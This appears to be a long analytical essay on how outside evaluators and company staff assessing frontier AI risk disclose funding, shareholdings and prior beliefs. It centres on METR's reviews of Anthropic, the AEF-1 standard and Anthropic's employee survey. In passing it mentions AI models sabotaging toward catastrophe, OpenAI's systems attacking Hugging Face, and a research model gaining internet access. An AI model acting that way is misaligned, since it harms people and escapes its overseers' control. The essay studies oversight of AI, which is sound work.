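But the report also left Mowshowitz modestly less confident that the risk was low, which was presumably the opposite of its intended effect. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments and assumed that Anthropic had presented the best it could find. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule. If strong arguments are more likely to exist when a system is safe, finding only weak ones is evidence that it isn't. A reader who had expected even weaker arguments could have finished the same report reassured.

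### METR, Anthropic and the early-warning threshold

Agreement on a conclusion can hide a disagreement about evidence. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report but not the case for it. METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In Bayesian terms, METR put the survey's likelihood ratio close to 1. METR's confidence in the conclusion came from other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

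The August report led to a disagreement about a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company plans to do as its models become more capable. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can cross it without having a model that could replace its researchers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

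Anthropic reported publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, so it had not crossed the threshold. It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

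Someone can hold both positions, believing that the warning threshold has been crossed and that the danger is still some way off. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes the threshold as a "potential early warning", not as evidence that the threat has arrived. It is mainly worried about a later stage in which AI research becomes self-reinforcing and brings the equivalent of at least a thousandfold scale-up within a year.

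The dispute over the threshold was also narrower than it looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in Anthropic's private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Yet the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

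Zinner and Brinsa trace the difference mostly to how Anthropic described its figures, not to what anyone believed beforehand. Access to evidence does not explain it well either, because METR and Anthropic had largely the same material, which only the public lacked. What Anthropic wrote in private is close to what METR wrote in public. "Plausible" adds to the confusion because it could mean a 10% or a 45% chance. If each had published a probability that the threshold had been crossed, readers would know whether the two organisations disagreed at all.

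Priors may still have influenced how each team read ambiguous data, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October, published the same day, included data that could be read in several ways. METR relied partly on AECI, an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. In its main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, Brinsa reports. When several assumptions fit the data equally well, assessors have to judge which were more likely in the first place. Most of METR's team settled on a speed-up of about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

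Working out the cause took even more judgment. METR estimated that by October AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace. It called this estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. METR also reported that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

Readers can also interpret the threshold's wording differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the policy to require a doubling, plausibly because of AI, of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, but was again writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the position in July, while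 Cotra had figures that ran to October, so the two views do not contradict each other.

On 9 November Anthropic stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading. It makes sense to act on expectations, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But a conclusion based on expectations depends on the forecasters' beliefs even more than one based on past data does. The public can't see Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because the company's redactions kept METR from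 publishing them.

### What readers already believed

People outside both organisations reacted to METR's October findings according to what they had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports making only minor updates, having made the major ones earlier. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. For someone with that expectation, a finding of about 2 times is a large surprise.

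In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon fully automating AI research, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The speed-up was evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress from the start. It was much weaker evidence about whether such a shortage would begin to matter later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.

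Davidson also noticed that the finding matters even to people who doubt that AI contributed much to the speed-up. If they accept that progress became faster, they have to conclude that it had become easier for some other reason, which would also strengthen the feedback loop, but at a different point. So the same speed-up should change different beliefs in different people, depending on which explanation they found more likely beforehand.

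Evidence can surprise even a sensible forecaster, so a major update does not imply that the earlier estimate was a mistake, as Mowshowitz argues it does. Someone who never has to update much may be well informed, or may be interpreting each new result to fit what they already believe. Dated forecasts from before the report would help to tell these apart, since people remember their earlier expectations poorly.

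## What outside evaluators of AI companies disclose

Outside evaluators publish a fair amount about who pays them but almost nothing about what they believed before they started. The closest they have to a shared rulebook is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, released on 4 December 2025. It is voluntary, runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete with each assessment.

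Some of the organisations that use AEF-1 also helped write it. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Conrad Stosz, the first-named author of AEF-1, heads governance at Transluce, and Charles Foster, another author, works on policy at METR. Professions often write their own rules because outsiders know less about the work. But people who write their own disclosure questions may leave out those that are awkward for them, so it is worth checking which ties the questions miss.

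### What AEF-1 requires

Much of the standard concerns evaluators' working conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented.

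AEF-1 is strictest about control. Section 2.2 requires that the company under assessment has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and disclosing such control does not satisfy the condition. For other ties, section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator whose staff own shares in the company could apparently meet this requirement by declaring them.

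Under this general duty, evaluators must report any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in them. AEF-1 covers shares held directly by staff and by their spouses, equivalent partners or dependants. Its wording is "direct equity", so shares in a trust or an investment fund may fall outside it. The checklist also includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors.

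Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. This leaves room for very different policies, as METR's and Transluce's show.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 has the plainest rule on payment, which bars rewards that depend on findings. Banning company control of evaluators would not be enough, because a company can offer an evaluator a bonus for favourable findings without controlling it. The letter also rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, and those with "other significant commercial business" with them.

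That last condition could exclude a firm that already evaluates Anthropic. In October, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The two companies had announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could be large enough to meet those criteria but still fail the Forum's condition.

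Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 is limited by design because it applies to one evaluation at a time. In their account, independence also requires the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep assessing new models. An evaluator might be free to publish what it wants this year but rely on resources that the company could withdraw next year. They saw a version of this problem in joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running the models, and the institutes that led each exercise ran them.

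None of the conditions Adan and colleagues describe concerns what evaluators believe. Two assessors with priors of 2% and 40%, as in the earlier example, could therefore give identical checklist answers and still reach opposite decisions.

### METR's policy and Transluce's

METR handles company money mainly by refusing it, and its website says it also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. It relies on foundations and individual donors, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It also uses what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use of their models. Its claim to take no company funding therefore depends on not counting these free tokens as funding.

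Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from AI developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, as long as no funder gains editorial control. Transluce must disclose whether an evaluation was paid for and require the developer to do the same. When the policy was last updated, Transluce had done no paid evaluations and had received no money directly from AI companies. But it reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations.

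Transluce is now reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations on site. The 6% of its funding tied to OpenAI might lead it to go easy on the company, but the 32% from people who work for OpenAI's main rival could push it the other way, since those donors might welcome a harsh finding. The percentages don't settle which way Transluce would lean, if either, and they leave out the number of donors. Losing a donor's support would be a much bigger threat if one person gave the whole 32% than if a hundred people did.

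METR also has a conflict-of-interest test for the people on each assessment team. It writes down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then asks whether publishing all this would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes the test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a critique of the Forum's members.

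This test covers ties that a fixed list would miss, such as a close friendship or an old business partnership. Including each person's contribution is also sensible, because a shareholder who draws the charts can do less damage than one who decides what counts as a failure. The test's weakness is that METR's own people have to imagine how an outsider would react. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people badly underestimated how much their roles had swayed them, and colleagues who share a tie may find it equally hard to see why an outsider would object. METR could get a better answer by showing the details to a few outsiders.

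METR says on its website that it will mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any "unmitigated conflicts" in its reports. Read literally, this would let METR leave out a conflict it believes it has dealt with. Readers would then have to trust METR's judgment that, say, moving someone to a different part of the project was enough.

### What METR disclosed about its work on Anthropic

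METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research discloses an unusual amount about the evaluator's position. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October, and that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

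Adan and colleagues would treat the tokens differently from a grant. They classify philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, because the provider can't withdraw them at will during the funded period, and credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. METR could probably have paid for some data analysis itself, so the tokens alone seem unlikely to have swayed its findings. But it could not have bought the interviews or the internal data elsewhere, and that access was worth far more to this assessment than anything a statement about payment would cover.

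Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

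An earlier review had worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto their whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR staff made small changes after comments from the company but changed none of their conclusions. A veto can matter even when nobody uses it, because reviewers know about it while they write, which is a good reason to disclose a company's rights over a text as well as how it used them.

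Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about working there. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate because discussing a job is not the same as having one. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures section of METR's own report, where METR revealed them even though the checklist question did not require it.

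In such a small team, one person's interests could have mattered a great deal, depending on what that person did. It is less clear which finding would have pleased the prospective employer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold, which contradicted the company's public position. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to read that it was improving its models twice as fast as before. A reader who learns about the job talks has reason for caution but can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

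### The ties that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 misses

Bak-Coleman's first post, in November, argued that rich investors in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the Forum's members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity linked to them funded the inspectors. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman critiqued in a second post on 3 December.

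Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of the conflicts of interest in the following invented case. A man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, who has invested in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. While the organisation is evaluating the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report.

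The employment question covers only current jobs, as Bak-Coleman points out, while the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, but this was not in the report's checklist. In another, a co-author of a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its own safety report on that model.

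The general duty in section 2.4 could still cover all these cases, because a recent employer is an obvious potential conflict. It seems to have worked for the evaluator in job talks but not for the former OpenAI employee, though the same organisation completed both checklists. A question covering a fixed period, such as four years, would have left less to METR's discretion. Such a question would be easy to add, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it.

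The control rule in section 2.2 covers only the company under assessment, not its competitors. OpenAI could therefore control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking the rule, although the organisation would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

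**Family, friends and colleagues.** AEF-1's questions about shares cover only the evaluator's household, so they leave out close friends and the sister in Bak-Coleman's story. METR disclosed that its staff had social ties to AI companies, but not who had them or how close they were. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. An evaluator could declare such a relationship confidentially to a colleague who assigns the work, which would protect the privacy of both people in the relationship.

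Any evaluator who hopes to assess a company's next model has a reason not to annoy the company. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Disclosing this incentive would not help readers much, since almost every outside evaluator would have to make the same disclosure. The remedy has to come from the terms of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends fixing access rights before a review begins, so that a company can't restrict them in response to uncomfortable findings. The Forum's letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Other ways of paying evaluators could also help.

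METR's record is some evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. Three months after METR published its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR staff began working inside Anthropic with much better access than before. The review evidently did not end the relationship. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so this doesn't show how the company would respond to an evaluator who thought a model was too dangerous to release.

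The questions about shares cover only the evaluator, its staff and their households, so a donor could own a large part of an AI company without appearing in the answers. As worded on its website, METR's ban on donations from frontier company employees does not mention outside investors. METR's list of supporters includes many foundations and individuals but not what they own.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. No single report is likely to change that sum much. But a field that expects funding from the proceeds has an interest in the companies' success, and its members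 could all share the resulting bias without any of them standing out.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. Those steps would reduce the conflicts, and a fuller disclosure form would let evaluators report them. Bak-Coleman replies that the problem lies in the structure and in how the public sees it, whatever any individual has done.

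Bak-Coleman is mostly right about the checklist's wording, but the post's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes too far. A list of ties shows that people had opportunities and motives for bias, not that they acted on them. AEF-1 is also a set of minimum conditions, and its general duty to disclose is broader than its specific questions. The Forum had already conceded in its letter, written before either post, that "far more work will be necessary".

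### Goodfire and FrontierMath

Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor, invested in Goodfire, the embedded evaluator that OpenAI had considered buying, as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that neither company has publicly announced whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not disqualify Goodfire because of it. The Forum's letter is less clear. It says embedded evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which could mean that no such company may hold any shares in an evaluator, or only that none may own the whole firm. The incentives are also unclear, because Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, but Goodfire has its own reasons to please OpenAI.

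Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI point in different directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. To judge them, a reader would need to know how large Anthropic's stake is, whether it comes with a board seat or voting rights, and whether talks with OpenAI could resume. It would also help to know what Goodfire sees inside OpenAI, since a competitor with influence over an evaluator might care more about that information than about the evaluator's verdict.

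Evaluators sometimes sign contracts that stop them from disclosing a tie to an AI company when disclosure matters most. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not reveal until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

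Epoch's staff said in January 2025 that their contract had barred them from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set held back for checking, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on the right to tell them sooner.

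People judging the o3 score in December needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen much of its content, but those who had read the original paper in November had no way to find out. This doesn't mean that OpenAI cheated. AEF-1 is about evaluations of particular systems, so a completed checklist would have exposed the problem only if it also covered the people who build tests. Evaluators could guard against this more reliably by refusing any contract that bars them from naming their funders.

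Epoch AI now has a public page on its funding, where it says that it takes no particular stance on AI policy and that its staff have diverse opinions on how society should handle AI. That is more than most evaluators disclose, but a reader still can't tell what the person who wrote a given test expected it to show.

### What governments ask of outside evaluators

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that general-purpose models could cause. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to bringing in qualified, independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The Code does not require evaluators to publish their interests.

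It also leaves open how independent an evaluator must be. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence, meaning freedom from managerial, financial or operational influence by the company whose model they test. In July, the Commission's AI Office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Participants had to show experience of evaluating general-purpose AI models, so some of them may later be scored under the criteria they commented on.

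A score would make evaluators easier to compare than a list of ties does. But someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for a donation from an employee compared with a recent job, and there is little evidence on which to base that decision. The proposal is not yet binding, and the Commission's summary does not mention public declarations or evaluators' beliefs.

The AI Act has firmer rules for its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. They count as assessors because the AI Office can act on their warnings. Members must be independent of AI providers and must publicly declare their interests. The public therefore has a right to see the interests of an expert who sends a warning but, oddly, not those of the evaluator whose test results the expert relied on.

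Canada's innovation department, ISED, offers non-binding advice in a post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post proposes that evaluators disclose their relationship with the company that developed or deployed the system, so that readers can judge whether they need a further independent test. It also suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. The same approach could work for evaluators' personal interests, with the public told that a conflict exists and a government body given the names and amounts.

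In the United States, the main duties fall on developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not require those evaluators to declare their interests. An earlier draft would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Calls for outside assessment have grown since then. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

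| Rule or advice | Is it binding? | Must evaluators' declarations be public? | Does it ask for prior beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is; the Code is voluntary | No | No |
| European Commission's scoring proposal | Not yet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canadian advice | No | It recommends disclosure | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No | No |

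AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who audits the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs Schellman, and a note at the top of the article discloses that the firm sells the accredited AI assurance services under discussion. This short disclosure is good because it identifies the interest, makes its direction obvious, and comes before the argument.

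The Canadian advice comes closest to covering an evaluator's beliefs. It recommends that evaluators explain why they chose their methods and report how uncertain their results are. But the uncertainty it describes comes mostly from sampling. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. An evaluator can calculate that range without disclosing whether the score surprised them or how likely they had thought the model was to be dangerous.

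## What company staff who assess their own models disclose

Company employees write most safety cases, run most dangerous-capability evaluations and make the deployment decisions. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so most of these employees stand to gain or lose far more money from the result than an outside evaluator does.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each advanced model. Senior executives accept or reject the recommendations, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* objects that nine of the 11 directors of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board, where they have obligations to investors. That count covers the Foundation's whole board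 rather than the committee, but it means most of the people at the top of the process have divided duties.

### How shares tie staff to a release

Employees usually receive shares in instalments over several years, and if they leave, they lose any they haven't yet received. The shares' value depends on the company's success, which depends partly on releasing good models on time. While a company is private, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors or buys them back. After a stock-market listing, they can sell to anyone, although insiders commonly have to wait some months first.

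Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each for a Nasdaq listing on 19 November. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though a few very large holdings probably account for much of the total. A 1% change in the share price would change the value of the average holding by about $440,000. Existing holders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, so the listing did little to reduce insiders' financial stake.

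OpenAI is still private, but it filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June (AP, 2026). Its staff have already sold many of their shares. 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) reports that about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company bought back roughly $7 billion more from current and former staff, at a valuation of $852 billion.

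Selling shares can make an assessor more independent. Someone with $30 million in the bank can risk annoying an employer, while a colleague who joined too late to sell may have almost all their wealth dependent on the share price over the next few years. Declaring that an assessor "holds shares" would not distinguish between them, since most staff at these companies do. A more informative declaration would give the rough size of the holding relative to the person's other wealth, how much of it they would lose by leaving, and when they can next sell.

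Owning shares can also give people a reason to be cautious about release, because a serious accident could cut the company's value. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The incentive to favour release is therefore strongest where an accident is unlikely but would do much more harm than the company could pay for, which is the kind of risk that safety cases are supposed to address.

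### Names, dissent and probabilities in company documents

A few risk reports name the people responsible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers. It concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The company published the internal review alongside one by METR. Publishing an internal review gives staff who disagree a place to say so under their own names. The byline doesn't list anyone's shares, and the headline conclusion is in words rather than numbers.

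OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, lists the teams and boards responsible for managing risk but contains nothing about the shareholdings or pay of the people who assess it. Under the terms it announced in November, OpenAI does have a protocol on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. It may also have unpublished rules for its own staff, which outsiders can't judge.

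Under the framework, test results inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but the decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An assessor's prior can influence the decision most through this judgment. The company estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but the framework's tiers describe what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. For example, a tier for cyberattacks covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

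OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice makes its decisions less sensitive to optimistic priors. An assessor who puts the chance at 5% and another who puts it at 30% might both be unable to rule it out, and so reach the same decision. They could still disagree about how small a chance has to be before they can ignore it.

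OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This record would be a natural place to include each Safety Advisory Group member's probabilities, including those of any who disagreed, but the framework does not mention doing so.

Such documents are becoming more important. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. After a research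 model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, so staff with a financial interest in progress can evidently still decide to stop for a while.

The incentives differ between these stages. Holding back a finished model delays revenue that investors may already expect. Stopping a training run wastes computing time and may give up a lead over rivals, but few people outside the company need to hear about it. Assessors may therefore face less commercial pressure in the early reviews, but the public also has less chance to notice a bad decision.

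### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Company staff sometimes provide the evidence as well as the judgment. By February 2026, Claude models did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. METR found in its review that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating research.

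The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result would not have ruled out a substantial risk.

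Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of the five then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct the count.

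Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing in the model's system card, the report it publishes with a new model, that the five had answered differently at first. Many companies would have published only the final count. But nobody followed up with people who might have misread the question and answered too low, so the procedure could correct errors in only one direction. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

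The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. It told staff that the survey was a main input into whether the model needed ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards understating what the model could do. It also let respondents know which answer would make more work for the company.

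A record of the respondents' shareholdings would have been of limited help. Most of them probably owned shares, and 16 people are too few to reveal a pattern. Suppose four of the five higher answers had come from the eight people with the smallest holdings and one from the eight with the largest. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. The shareholdings would be more informative if Anthropic combined many such surveys, or asked the same question of people who knew the model well but owned no shares.

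Their earlier expectations would have added more. Two employees could both put the chance that the model can replace a researcher at 30%, even if one started at 5% and was impressed by the model while the other started at 60% and was disappointed. By Bayes' rule, the first treated their experience as evidence of about 8 to 1 in favour, and the second as evidence of about 3.5 to 1 against. The survey would record the same answer for both. A reader who knew the starting points would see that the same model had moved the two in opposite directions, and would want to know why.

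METR recommended several changes that would take little effort. Anthropic could offer an answer such as "less than 1%" or let people give any percentage, survey more staff, use more neutral wording, and state how much experience each person had with the model. It could also ask for a percentage before people try the model, and publish the first answers next to any later revisions. METR's earlier research on how AI affects programmers' work made it doubt that people answer such questions accurately, so even a much better survey would need other evidence alongside it.

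### Whether safety staff should own shares

AI safety researchers, including some Anthropic employees, have publicly debated whether people in safety roles should accept shares in their employer at all. Critics argue that someone who decides whether a model is safe enough should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't, because even honourable people may lean towards the convenient reading of ambiguous evidence. They see owning shares in other AI companies as a smaller problem, since employees have much more influence over their own company's value than over the rest of the market.

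Some employees who own shares in their company say they never think about them when they argue for something that would cost the company money. This is weak evidence that the shares don't influence them, since the agents in the valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues also failed to notice most of their own bias. A better reply is that shares are a small influence compared with friends, colleagues, status and the place where people live. An employee who gave up every share would still work among people who believe in the company and would still have a salary to lose. This may well be true, but it is a reason to deal with the social pressures as well as the financial ones.

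Other employees plan to give away much of their wealth, and some have made binding pledges to charity. A pledge stops donors from spending the money on themselves, but they still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because the charity would get more. One employee has argued that their own shares add almost nothing to this motive, since colleagues with similar aims will give away vastly more. If so, an employee who owned no shares could still want the company to prosper for the sake of those colleagues' donations. This makes the conflict harder to remove, and a declaration limited to personal shareholdings wouldn't reveal it.

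The most practical objection to making safety staff turn down shares is that it could make them harder to hire. If they got nothing in return, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money would tend to choose those colleagues' jobs instead. It also seems unfair to ask the people doing the most cautious work to take the largest pay cut.

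Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would meet most of this objection, but not all of it, because shares can rise. OpenAI's valuation went from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion the following year. If its share price rose in proportion, an employee who took $1 million in cash instead of shares would have missed a gain of about $700,000. Some people would still take the cash, and a company would need only enough of them to fill the few jobs that involve approving a safety case or a release. Asking a whole safety department to divest is much harder to justify, since most of its members never make such decisions.

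Some defenders also think a warning carries more weight when it comes from a shareholder. An employee can tell colleagues that delaying a model will cost them all money and that they should do it anyway. This may work inside the company, but outsiders can't easily tell which statements serve the company's interest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the dangers of AI to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation.

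Anthropic's listing makes divestment easier. Employees of a private company often had no way to sell their shares. Once any waiting period ends, Anthropic's employees will be able to sell, and a company in that position could reasonably ask the people who approve its safety cases why they have kept their shares.

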